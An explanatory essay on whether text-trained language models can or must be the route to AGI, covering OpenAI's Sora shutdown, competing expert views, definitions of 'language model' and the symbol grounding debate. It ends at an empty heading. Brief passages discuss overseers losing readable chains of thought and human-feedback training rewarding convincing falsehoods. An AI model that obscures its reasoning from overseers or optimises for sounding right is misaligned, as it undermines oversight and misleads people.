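# Is text the only path to superintelligence, and must AGI be a large language model?

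## The claim and the separate statements inside it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict text and then goes through further training; ChatGPT runs on one. Researchers disagree about whether such systems can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do, or whether machines will also need sight, a body or experience of their own. In April 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI." Earlier that month, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, had told an audience that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on language models reaching human-level intelligence, an idea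 he called "complete BS," according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

Some developers and forecasters make a broader claim than Brockman's. They think the best route to superintelligence is through models trained mainly on text, and that systems trained on video or in robots are unlikely to become intelligent in their own right by 2030. This claim has several parts, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

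### How these systems learn

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are word fragments represented as numbers. A patch of an image or video can also serve as a token. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by lowering the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over a very large body of text. For a single token, this penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred.

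A network fresh from pretraining continues text and does little else. The essay *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* describes such a model being asked about a capital city and then writing similar text for some time, as if it were completing a quiz sheet. Developers therefore train it further, beginning with the format of a conversation. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Brockman described OpenAI's sequence as a new pretrained base, then practice at solving problems, then a "last mile" of behavior and usability. Reinforcement learning has gone furthest in mathematics and programming, where a checker can mark an answer right or wrong, whereas the quality of a poem is harder to grade.

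A multimodal model learns from text together with images, sound or video. A world model predicts how a situation will change. In LeCun's definition, it takes the current state of the world, *s*, and an imagined action, *a*, and predicts the resulting state, *s′ = f(s, a)*. A machine with a good *f* can plan by running many possible actions through the model, comparing the predicted outcomes and choosing an action before it moves. People also use the term more loosely for video generators, which predict how a scene will look but may take no action as input.

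Superintelligence means a system far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, which is a higher standard than AGI. People set these standards at different levels. Brockman said OpenAI was "70-80%" of the way to AGI and expected to have it within the next couple of years, but by AGI he meant a system with uneven abilities that could do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer. LeCun complained at Brown that present systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world." A machine could meet Brockman's standard and still be helpless in that way, so the two disagree partly about what counts as success.

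### OpenAI's bet and the end of Sora

OpenAI had recently sounded more like LeCun. When it released a new version of its video generator, Sora, it wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that systems able to simulate the world "will be critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world." Six months later, on March 24, 2026, it announced that it would shut Sora down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power while every leading AI company was short of it. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

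Brockman gave Kantrowitz reasons that were mostly about priorities. OpenAI's top two were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and the company did not have enough compute (processing power) for even those two. Brockman called Sora an incredible model but said it belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series of language models. OpenAI builds the two in very different ways, and keeping up both is hard when compute is limited. OpenAI kept image generation because its image generator uses the GPT architecture.

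Brockman said this was a matter of "sequencing and timing", not a ranking of the two lines of research by importance, because the applications OpenAI had always hoped for were coming within reach of the GPT models. He gave the example of a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, then gave it to a model and had a solution 12 hours later. Research on Sora would continue for robotics, which Brockman expected to be transformative but thought was still somewhat in the research phase. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by doubling down on text, Brockman answered, "Absolutely, yes," and said that one has to make a bet in this field.

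These are sensible reasons for a company to drop a product. They are poor evidence that the abandoned branch leads nowhere, and Brockman did not say that it does. In the same interview Brockman remarked that in deep learning every idea that is mathematically sound starts to give pretty good results, and named world models as one place where the technology works. Nor was Brockman defending text-only learning, in which all the training data is text, code and mathematics included. The GPT series also handles speech and images. What OpenAI is betting on is better described as the text route: start from text pretraining, then add reinforcement learning, tools and other kinds of data to the same model. (How far one can stretch the term "language model" to cover the result is a separate dispute.)

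The bet looked stronger by the end of the year. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers still assumed that the best approach to robotics was to build on models like Sora. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that by November they had found they could apply general models such as GPT-6 Astra to robots directly, and that the company had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group. Guanya Shi, who works on robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, read this as a sign that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem." But the move may also have had a financial motive, since OpenAI had reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and was under pressure to narrow its focus. Another company may also revive Sora. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks to pass it to a film-technology startup co-founded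 by Sora's former head of research, though the two sides had not settled terms, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*.

### Five statements

Someone who says that text is the path to superintelligence may mean any of the following.

| Name | Statement | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Systems trained mainly on text can reach AGI or superintelligence. | A limit that more text, compute and later training cannot remove |
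| Priority | Such systems will get there first. | A different kind of system that gets there earlier |
| Exclusivity | No other kind of system can get there. | One general intelligence of another kind |
| Form | An AGI must itself be a language model. | One AGI that is not a language model, whoever or whatever built it |
| Date | No independent system trained on video or in robots will be generally intelligent by 2030. | One such system before the deadline |

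"Independent" in the last row means that the system's general intelligence does not come from a language model inside it or one used to train it. A robot that runs on GPT-6 Astra, for example, would not count as independent.

Suppose that a text-trained system reaches AGI in 2028, and that another laboratory succeeds in 2034 with a machine that learned only from video and from moving a body around. Then sufficiency, priority and the date are all true, while exclusivity and form are false. Because this scenario is consistent, exclusivity and form do not follow from the other three claims, even taken together. Similarly, piston-engined airplanes with propellers were the first airplanes to cross the Atlantic, in 1919, and no jet had done so by 1930, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that an airplane needs a propeller to cross an ocean.

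A few of these statements do imply others. Priority implies sufficiency, because a system must be able to reach the goal to reach it first. Form implies exclusivity, because a language model is by definition a network that learned from text first. But exclusivity does not imply form, because an AGI might need text and yet learn from it by some method other than predicting it.

Success on the text route could even make the form statement false. OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher, which Brockman said would take over the full work of one of the company's research scientists. If language models become good enough at AI research, they may discover a better design than their own. Text-trained systems would then have reached AGI first, but the superintelligence that followed might not be a language model.

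According to *Superintelligence From First Principles* (domrigby, 2025), Jack Morris's essay on superintelligence defines it as a model that outperforms humans at all tasks, then assumes that this model will be a text-trained transformer (the network design behind today's language models). The reason given is that text has already passed through human minds, which compress what they take in, so it carries more information than other data and often traces a line of thought. If this is right, it is a good reason to expect text-trained systems to reach superintelligence sooner, but it does not rule out a machine getting there more slowly by learning from poorer data.

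Exclusivity in its strongest form is false, because people became generally intelligent without internet text and, for most of the history of the species, without any writing. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, observes that the human brain is itself a neural network and qualifies as an AGI. One fair reply is that people have spoken language, so the example does not show that intelligence can do without language altogether. Another is that the brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, a process no laboratory can repeat. But both replies turn exclusivity into a prediction that nobody will build a general intelligence by another route with the data, chips and methods at hand. That may well be correct, but the prediction needs a year attached, and then it differs little from the date statement.

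The well-known skeptics also have different objections. LeCun says language models are not enough, but grants that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He repeated both points in Seoul in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* collects several other positions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks that scaling up language models will not be enough without further breakthroughs. Developers might build those breakthroughs into a language model, however. Richard Sutton and David Silver want systems to learn from their own experience instead of from human knowledge, so they object more to the training data than to the network. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills and places current models very low on that scale, but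 one could agree with him and still expect those models to do most human work.

On the other side, the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown compares token prediction to biological evolution, a simple rule that produces great complexity at sufficient scale. The comparison is an argument that token prediction is enough to produce intelligence, but it also counts against the claim that text is the only path, since evolution produced intelligence without text.

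### What turns on the answer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are putting tens of billions of dollars into scaling language models. Quartz calls world models "a side bet" by comparison, and LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised a little over $1 billion. If scaling language models is not sufficient for AGI, most of the industry's spending will produce useful software but not AGI. Safety research faces a similar risk. Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a very different and more "brain-like" kind of AI, estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that probably more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence. If it does come from a different kind of AI, much of what they have learned about controlling language models may not carry over.

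The answer also affects how soon AGI may come, though less than people often assume. LeCun said at Brown that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. Many people conclude that if language models cannot reach AGI, it must be far off. Alexander disputes this inference using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted *n* years will probably last about *n* more. In its simplest form, the law gives a chance of *n/(n + t)* that the wait will last more than another *t* years. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so there is a one-in-four chance of an equally large breakthrough within three years. For something as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same chance applies to a period of about five years. Alexander adds that most of the five years between the transformer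 and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the big computers now exist. A rule of thumb applied to single intervals is a weak basis for a forecast, and a breakthrough as large as the transformer might still fall short of AGI. The rule does show, however, that a skeptic about language models needs a further argument before concluding that there is plenty of time.

Whether an AGI is a language model also affects how easily people could read its reasoning. Today's language models can work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which developers can search for errors or signs of bad intent. These steps may leave out part of what produced the answer, and further reinforcement learning could push them away from plain language. An AGI would therefore not be transparent just because it was a language model, but its overseers would have some text to read.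 A machine that planned with the kind of world model LeCun proposes could compare predicted states of the world as long lists of numbers, and its overseers would see no sentences unless its builders added a part that put the plan into words.

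## What counts as a large language model

Whether an AGI must be a language model depends on how broadly one defines "language model." Brockman, who expects "text models" to reach AGI, also told Kantrowitz that speech, images and programming all fit in "one technological envelope." In its *Model Training Notice*, Anthropic describes Claude as a large language model trained on "text, images and multimedia."

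A large language model can be defined by the data it learned from, the objective it was trained on, its architecture, or the medium in which it reasons and answers. In 2020 the same models met all four criteria. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was a transformer that learned from text by predicting the next token, and it answered in text. Since then, some models have met only some of the criteria.

### Architecture, objective and medium

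A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position draw in information from earlier positions, and a second step transforms each vector separately. Finally, the network converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Only the first and last steps are specific to text. The layers between them can process whatever software can turn into vectors, so the same design also works for pictures and sound. A language model also doesn't have to be a transformer. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's models, includes RecurrentGemma, a language model that replaces much of the attention with a running summary of the text so far.

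Next-token prediction, the usual training objective, gives the network a right answer at every position, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only a score for the whole response. Before reinforcement learning, the network's probabilities estimate what a writer would put next. Afterwards, the network still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities are closer to a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do. The phrase "it predicts the next token" therefore describes how the network was first trained better than it describes what the network now does.

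Large language models are also no longer limited to text. In 2024 OpenAI trained GPT-4o end to end on text, vision and audio, so one network handled all the inputs and outputs. It answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person does in conversation.

Tools and memory extend what a model can do without changing the network. To use a tool, the model writes a command in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more input. For memory, software saves notes from earlier conversations and inserts the relevant ones into the input. Brockman calls the surrounding software the harness and told Kantrowitz that progress is "no longer just about the model." People therefore use a system made of a network and a good deal of ordinary software, and the network may count as a language model even if the whole system does not.

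### What developers disclose about the data

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the highest band for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. GPT-6 Astra is therefore not a language model if the term covers only models that learn from text alone.

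But the line between text and other data is not sharp. OpenAI describes Astra as a "text-output model" and notes that the audio and video entered training partly as transcripts, captions or metadata. A lecture transcript is text even though it came from a recording. The corpus also includes "text-bearing images"; a scanned page, for example, is stored as an image but contains mostly text. OpenAI generated some of the data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

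The bands are too wide to show what share of the training was text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of smaller models that anyone can download, gives a maximum of 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, depending on the setting. At those rates, a billion images would come to roughly 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 1 to 11 percent of 10 trillion text tokens. But a developer with 50 billion images would have reported the same band, and at the higher rate those images would come to about 56 trillion tokens, more than five times the text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template balances disclosure against the protection of trade secrets.

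Google and Anthropic are no more precise about their training data. The online dataset *EU AI Act*, which collects these summaries, puts Gemini 3 Pro in the same top band for text, and Google (2026) describes the model's web data only as covering "a wide variety of media types and languages." Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a transformer with native support for text, vision and audio inputs. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the earlier card for both the architecture and the training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 begins its description of the data with "diverse datasets," and Anthropic's phrase about Claude gives no proportions. An outsider cannot work out from these documents how much video the networks received as moving pictures, or how much of the computing went into reinforcement learning.

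### Late fusion and native multimodal training

The stage at which images enter training also matters. The most common method, late fusion, adds vision to an existing language model. Developers train a model on text and, separately, train or reuse a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors summarizing its contents. They then add a small connector that converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for its tokens, and continue training on images paired with text. Sometimes they adjust only the connector and sometimes the whole model. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, call the result asymmetric because developers train the two parts on different data and for different objectives before joining them.

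In native multimodal training, one model learns from text and images together from the start. Text can still make up most of the data. Wu and colleagues assembled 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens for their experiments, so text was more than three-quarters of the total.

Companies use the word "native" loosely. Google DeepMind calls every Gemma 4 model natively multimodal, and the pretraining data did include images. But most of the models process images with a separate vision encoder, whose weights the developers held fixed during pretraining. Only the 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder. It converts each patch of 48 by 48 pixels, or each 40 milliseconds of raw sound, into a token-sized vector with little more than one matrix multiplication, and the transformer does the remaining processing.

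Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied how the transformer processes such input in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. They gave the 12B model 1,000 speech recordings, each with a neutral sentence and a plain gradient image, then swapped in other instructions and real photographs and compared the model's internal vectors for the speech. Through the first 12 of its 48 layers, the vectors hardly changed. The early layers processed sound without regard to the text or the picture, much as a separate encoder would. When the researchers ran text, image and sound through the early layers separately and joined them only afterwards, the model did equally well on questions that required all three. A second encoder-free model, Inkling-Small, gave broadly similar results, though its speech vectors stayed stable almost to the last layer.

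A network trained on all its types of data together can end up organized rather like one that engineers assembled from parts. This makes it hard to tell whether a finished network is a language model by looking at its structure. Any real difference between a language model that can process images and a general model that can produce language is more likely to lie in what each was trained on.

### Six hard cases

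The table applies the four criteria to borderline systems. "Partly" in the data column means text and other kinds of data.

| System | Text data | Next-token objective | Transformer | Text as medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style image generator | Partly | Yes, over image tokens | Yes | No, it puts out pictures |
| Text-diffusion model (DiffusionGemma) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model that reasons in hidden vectors | Yes | Partly | Yes | For answers only |
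| AlphaEvolve | The model inside it, partly | The model inside it, at first | The model inside it | Yes, mostly code |
| Robot controller built on a language model | Partly | Partly | Yes | No, if it puts out movements |
| Transformer trained only on video | No | Only if it predicts patches in order | Yes | No |

A GPT-style image generator produces a picture as a sequence of image tokens, predicting each one from the request and the tokens before it. A model's family name doesn't show whether it is a language model. Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash, a transformer trained on audio, video, images and text, produces video. Google lists it under Gemini, alongside its language models, and lists its Veo video generators separately.

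Text diffusion models do not use next-token prediction. Training usually involves blanking out or scrambling some of the tokens in a passage, and the network learns to restore them. To write, the model starts with a block of noise and improves the whole block over several passes, so later words can influence earlier ones. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* describes a Google DeepMind model of this kind, built on the Gemma 4 design, which works on 256 tokens at a time and can write more than 1,100 tokens a second. It responds to instructions in prose as Gemma does, so it would be odd to deny that it is a language model, and next-token prediction therefore cannot be essential to being one.

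A model could learn everything it knows from text and still do all its reasoning in hidden vectors instead of a written chain of thought. Normally, the network reduces its last vector to one token, writes that token down and continues from there. Meta's experimental Coconut, from 2024, instead fed the vector back in as the next input. The hidden steps had no correct token to match, so training improved them only through their effect on the words that followed. A vector can hold much more information than a token. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most log₂(262,000), or about 18 bits. A vector in the 12B model has 3,840 numbers, and at 16 bits each that is over 61,000 bits, although a network could use only a fraction of them reliably. However, nobody can read the hidden steps.

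AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a system that searches for better programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Language models propose changes, ordinary software runs and scores each new version, and the next round builds on the best ones. One result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49. The language models alone might never have found it, but the search could not have run without something that wrote sensible changes to code. AlphaEvolve as a whole is therefore not a language model, although its general knowledge comes from the language models it uses.

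Robot controllers divide similarly, by whether they output text or movements. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasons about physical scenes and answers in text, so it is as much a language model as Gemini is. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also usually starts from a language model, but it outputs movements. The distinction may matter less as general models start to control robots themselves. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Google's general-purpose Argon controlling a four-legged Spot robot. Argon built a simulation of a pedal bin so it could practice stepping on the pedal and throwing away soda cans.

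A transformer trained only on video is the reverse case of the diffusion model. If it predicts the next patch from the earlier ones, it has GPT's architecture and objective, yet hardly anyone would call it a language model. If it instead predicts a learned summary of the missing part, as in joint-embedding prediction, it shares only the architecture. So people don't use the term to mean a particular architecture or objective. The hidden-vector model suggests that a language model doesn't have to think in text either. The remaining criterion is the training data, which the leading models meet only to a degree.

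### A definition worth disputing

On a wide definition, a language model is any trained network that can read text and respond in text. The claim that AGI will be a language model is then almost trivially true. An AGI must do most of the cognitive work that people do, including reading and writing, so almost any neural network that qualified as an AGI would also be a language model. Even a machine of the kind LeCun proposes would count once its builders trained it to converse in text.

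On a narrow definition, a language model learns only from text, only by predicting the next token, and works only in words. GPT-3 fits this definition, but the most capable systems, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini, already do not. If the definition is left open, both sides can avoid conceding, because a supporter can count each new ingredient as part of the language model, while a skeptic can credit each success to whatever was added.

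A middle reading, that text pretraining supplies most of the system's general ability, avoids this. Later training, tools and images may greatly improve the system, but they build on a breadth of knowledge and skill that came from text. This is a claim about where an ability came from, and it could turn out to be false. The reading also works for the hard cases. The hidden-vector model qualifies, but the video-only transformer does not, however closely its code resembles GPT's. AlphaEvolve and robot controllers depend on text pretraining even where the whole system is not a language model.

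"Most" needs some care, because the ingredients interact. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a broad test after text pretraining alone, and 90 after pretraining and reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone it scores 0, because it never produces a correct answer to reward. Removing the pretraining therefore lowers the score by 90 points, and removing the reinforcement learning lowers it by 50. Those add up to 140, more than the 90 points the full system scored, so no division of the credit into percentages would be right.

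A better question is which ingredient gives one system the breadth to handle contract law, organic chemistry and boiler repair. On the middle reading, that ingredient is text. A system that became equally broad after learning from very little text would show that text is not necessary for such breadth. The middle reading would be refuted for today's models if they lost much of their breadth when developers removed images, video or reinforcement learning from training and used the freed computing power to train on more text.

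## Whether words can have meaning without senses

If text pretraining supplies most of a model's general ability, then a model can learn a great deal about boilers without ever seeing one. An argument older than language models says that it cannot, because words mean nothing to a machine that has met only other words. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A symbol gets its meaning from contact with the thing it stands for.
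2. A system trained only on text has contact only with other symbols.
3. So its symbols mean nothing to it.
4. A system whose symbols mean nothing to it cannot be generally intelligent.
5. So a system trained only on text cannot be generally intelligent.

The best-known versions defend the first three lines but offer little on the fourth, the one that bears on AGI. Researchers disagree even about the first three. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the people who work on language processing surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The textbook view has changed little. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded, meaning that nothing links it to the things it describes.

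### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, which gave the difficulty its name, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unknown word with other unknown words, so looking them up becomes a "merry-go-round" that never reaches a meaning. An adult who already speaks another language could succeed with great difficulty, much as cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought the task was impossible for a learner with no first language, and he compared the AI programs of the time to that learner. People could interpret a program's output, but the meaning was in their heads, as it is when they read a book.

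Harnad's solution was to start from perception. A system would store copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, learn which features separate horses from everything else, and attach the word "horse" to those features. It could then learn other words by description. Someone who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition and recognize the first one they see. So only some words need to be learned through perception. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) estimated how many by treating a dictionary as a network of words that define other words. About a tenth of the entries were enough to define all the rest, and even smaller sets would do. On Harnad's view, though, a system must connect some words to perception before it can learn what others mean from definitions.

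The 1990 paper was about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems and hoped they would handle perception. But a neural network that receives only text seems to be in a similar position to those programs, since it turns words into vectors and computes more vectors from them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call this a carousel of numbers.

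The best-known version of the argument as applied to language models is a thought experiment about an octopus. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting what each person will say next. It then cuts the cable and starts answering as one of them. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all they have. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

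Bender and Koller also propose two tests. A developer could train a model on any number of Java programs without showing it what the programs do, then ask it to run one. Or the developer could train a model on English text and a separate set of unlabeled photographs, then ask how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that the tests are unfair, and say this is the point, because the training data never contained the link between the words and anything else.

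Bender and Koller use the octopus story to argue that the octopus does not know what "bear" means and that its ignorance will eventually show in its answers. The second claim has held up poorly. They got nothing useful when they asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, for help with the bear, but by 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière could point out that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the islanders may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller had reasoned that because people constantly say new things, the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But a network that generalizes can produce replies it has not memorized. If it has learned from thousands of descriptions how people use sharp sticks and how bears react to noise, it can combine the two in an answer that nobody has written before.

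### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that many words have meaning even though nobody has had contact with the things they describe. Nobody has touched justice or seen a perpetual motion machine or an accordion the size of an aphid. Even words for ordinary objects need not depend on any particular object. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only as an entry in an online account, and people would still call it a stamp if someone paid for it so that a letter would be delivered. On this view, the concept is defined by its role among other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery.

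Text contains evidence about these roles because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also mention a 2017 result in which researchers matched words in two languages without a dictionary or any translated sentences. The method works because "dog" stands in roughly the same relations to other English words as *chien* does to other French ones, so the two networks of words can be aligned. A learner given only words, as in Harnad's dictionary example, can therefore still learn which words play the same role in the two languages.

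A language model may learn how "left" and "right" relate to other words and still not know what either refers to. If someone swapped the two words in every sentence ever written, their relations to the rest of the language would stay nearly the same, but the sentences would describe a mirror image of the world. Relations between words narrow down what the words could be about without settling it, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that these relations alone are enough for reference. They make an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning consists entirely in how they combine with other words. Much of mathematics is arguably similar, so the argument from grounding is weakest in the field where reinforcement learning has advanced language models the most.

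Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. The octopus lacks something, because it could not pick out a coconut on a beach. But people who did not know that water is H₂O also lacked something, and their word "water" still had meaning.

### Contact through other people

Even if meaning requires contact with the world, the contact need not be direct. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it, and be wrong about it, because their use of the word goes back through teachers, newspapers and books to people who have handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is one more link in a chain like this, because the world affected the people who wrote the text that shaped the model.

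Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a causal chain is not sufficient for representation. Smoke is causally connected to fire, but it does not represent fire to itself and cannot be mistaken about it. A representation must also have a function that it can fail to perform. Certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution selected them for it, and they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge. A model fresh from pretraining has the function of predicting the next token, which it can do perfectly while repeating a common falsehood. Developers then use human feedback to reward truthful answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model a function whose success depends on how the world is.

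This is the weakest part of their case, because the people who grade the answers see only text and may grade a convincing falsehood above an awkward truth. Training might then give the model the function of sounding right. Automatic tests of code are a better example, because a program passes only if it does what it should. Bender and Koller similarly grant that public collections of Java code include tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret those tests could conceivably learn what the code means. They say such a learner has partial grounding in addition to form. By that standard, their argument no longer covers a language model that has practiced programming with a computer to run its code, even if it has only ever received text.

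Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for words to refer to things. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. The network would link the word "football" to sights, sounds and kicking movements, but it would have learned only from recordings, just as a language model learns only from text.

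The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering notes in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. In the version in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), adding cameras and microphones would not help, because their signals would reach the person in the room as "just more Chinese." Anyone who rejects text-only understanding on Searle's grounds should therefore also reject it for models trained on video. Harnad can avoid this conclusion because he thinks that real sensing is a physical process and more than computation, but neither a video file nor a text file in a training set is such a process.

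The evidence from children also counts against learning language from passive video. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and an experiment in which infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. They conclude that children need to share attention with someone to learn language. If that is right and also holds for machines, the lack of interaction is a bigger problem for learning from text than the lack of pictures.

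### Thinking without perceiving

The idea that thought depends on the senses has a long history. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, although he made an exception for angels. In a January 2023 lecture, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024), the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether the exception could apply more widely. He defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. Such a being might think only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This description does not seem contradictory, so Chalmers takes such a being to be possible unless someone can show a hidden reason why it is not.

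Chalmers then considers some candidates for the hidden reason. One is that all concepts are built from sensory experience. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and even if all human concepts were built that way, it would not follow that a machine's must be. Another is that all thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings. This is plausible for thoughts about water, because which liquid a person means by "water" depends partly on which liquid is around them. It is harder to see why the thought that two plus two is four would depend on the thinker's surroundings.

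A pure thinker could not fully grasp redness, pain or what it is to dance, and its idea of space would be purely mathematical. With no connection to Barack Obama, it could at best think of someone who fits a certain description. Chalmers then lets the thinker exchange text, which makes it more like a language model. It can now learn from other people that Obama was president and came from Hawaii, and so think about Obama in particular, as most people who have never met him do. It still cannot fully grasp redness.

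The lecture replies to one argument, and Chalmers does not claim to show that any language model thinks. His case also rests on what seems conceivable, and people have easily conceived of things that turned out to be impossible. Even if pure thinkers are possible, training a network on text might not produce one. A being that started out with the concepts of number and cause would count as a pure thinker, but a language model has to get those concepts from its data.

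### What people blind from birth know

People blind from birth provide some evidence, at least about the absence of one sense. Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke supposed that a blind person could memorize facts about color without understanding them. Later studies found nearly the reverse.

In their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a girl blind from infancy. When they told her to "look up", she raised her hands and kept her head still. She had worked out that looking means exploring with the sense one has. She also understood that other people look with their eyes, and would hold up an object for her mother to see.

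Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults who were blind from birth, and two groups of sighted adults, to sort and compare animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and color. The groups agreed substantially on everything except color, the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. If the blind participants had learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on color. Instead they seemed to reason from the kind of animal, inferring, for example, that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

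In 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues returned to color and found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But like sighted people, they judged that two bananas are more likely to share a color than two cars are, since a banana's color depends on what kind of thing it is, while people choose the color of a car. They also made similar judgments about invented objects and gave similar explanations. They had learned how color works from conversation, although they were unsure of many of the particular facts.

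These findings count against the claim that words for something one cannot perceive are empty, but they do not show that language could replace every sense at once. The participants had bodies, could touch and hear, and had learned to talk with people who were attending to the same things. A blind person knows from touch what a surface is and can build an idea of color as something surfaces have, but a text-only system has no experience of surfaces to start from. Chalmers makes the same point about Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but could touch, smell and taste, and who had seen and heard as a baby. He knows of no one born without any working senses and thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think.

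The comparison with blind people understates what text can do in one respect. People have little reason to tell a blind friend that bananas are yellow, but a model trained on trillions of words will have read it many times. A model should therefore do better than blind people on the color facts that they miss. Researchers can also measure whether a model can build the theory, and they will learn more about language models that way than from the analogy.

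### From meaning to ability

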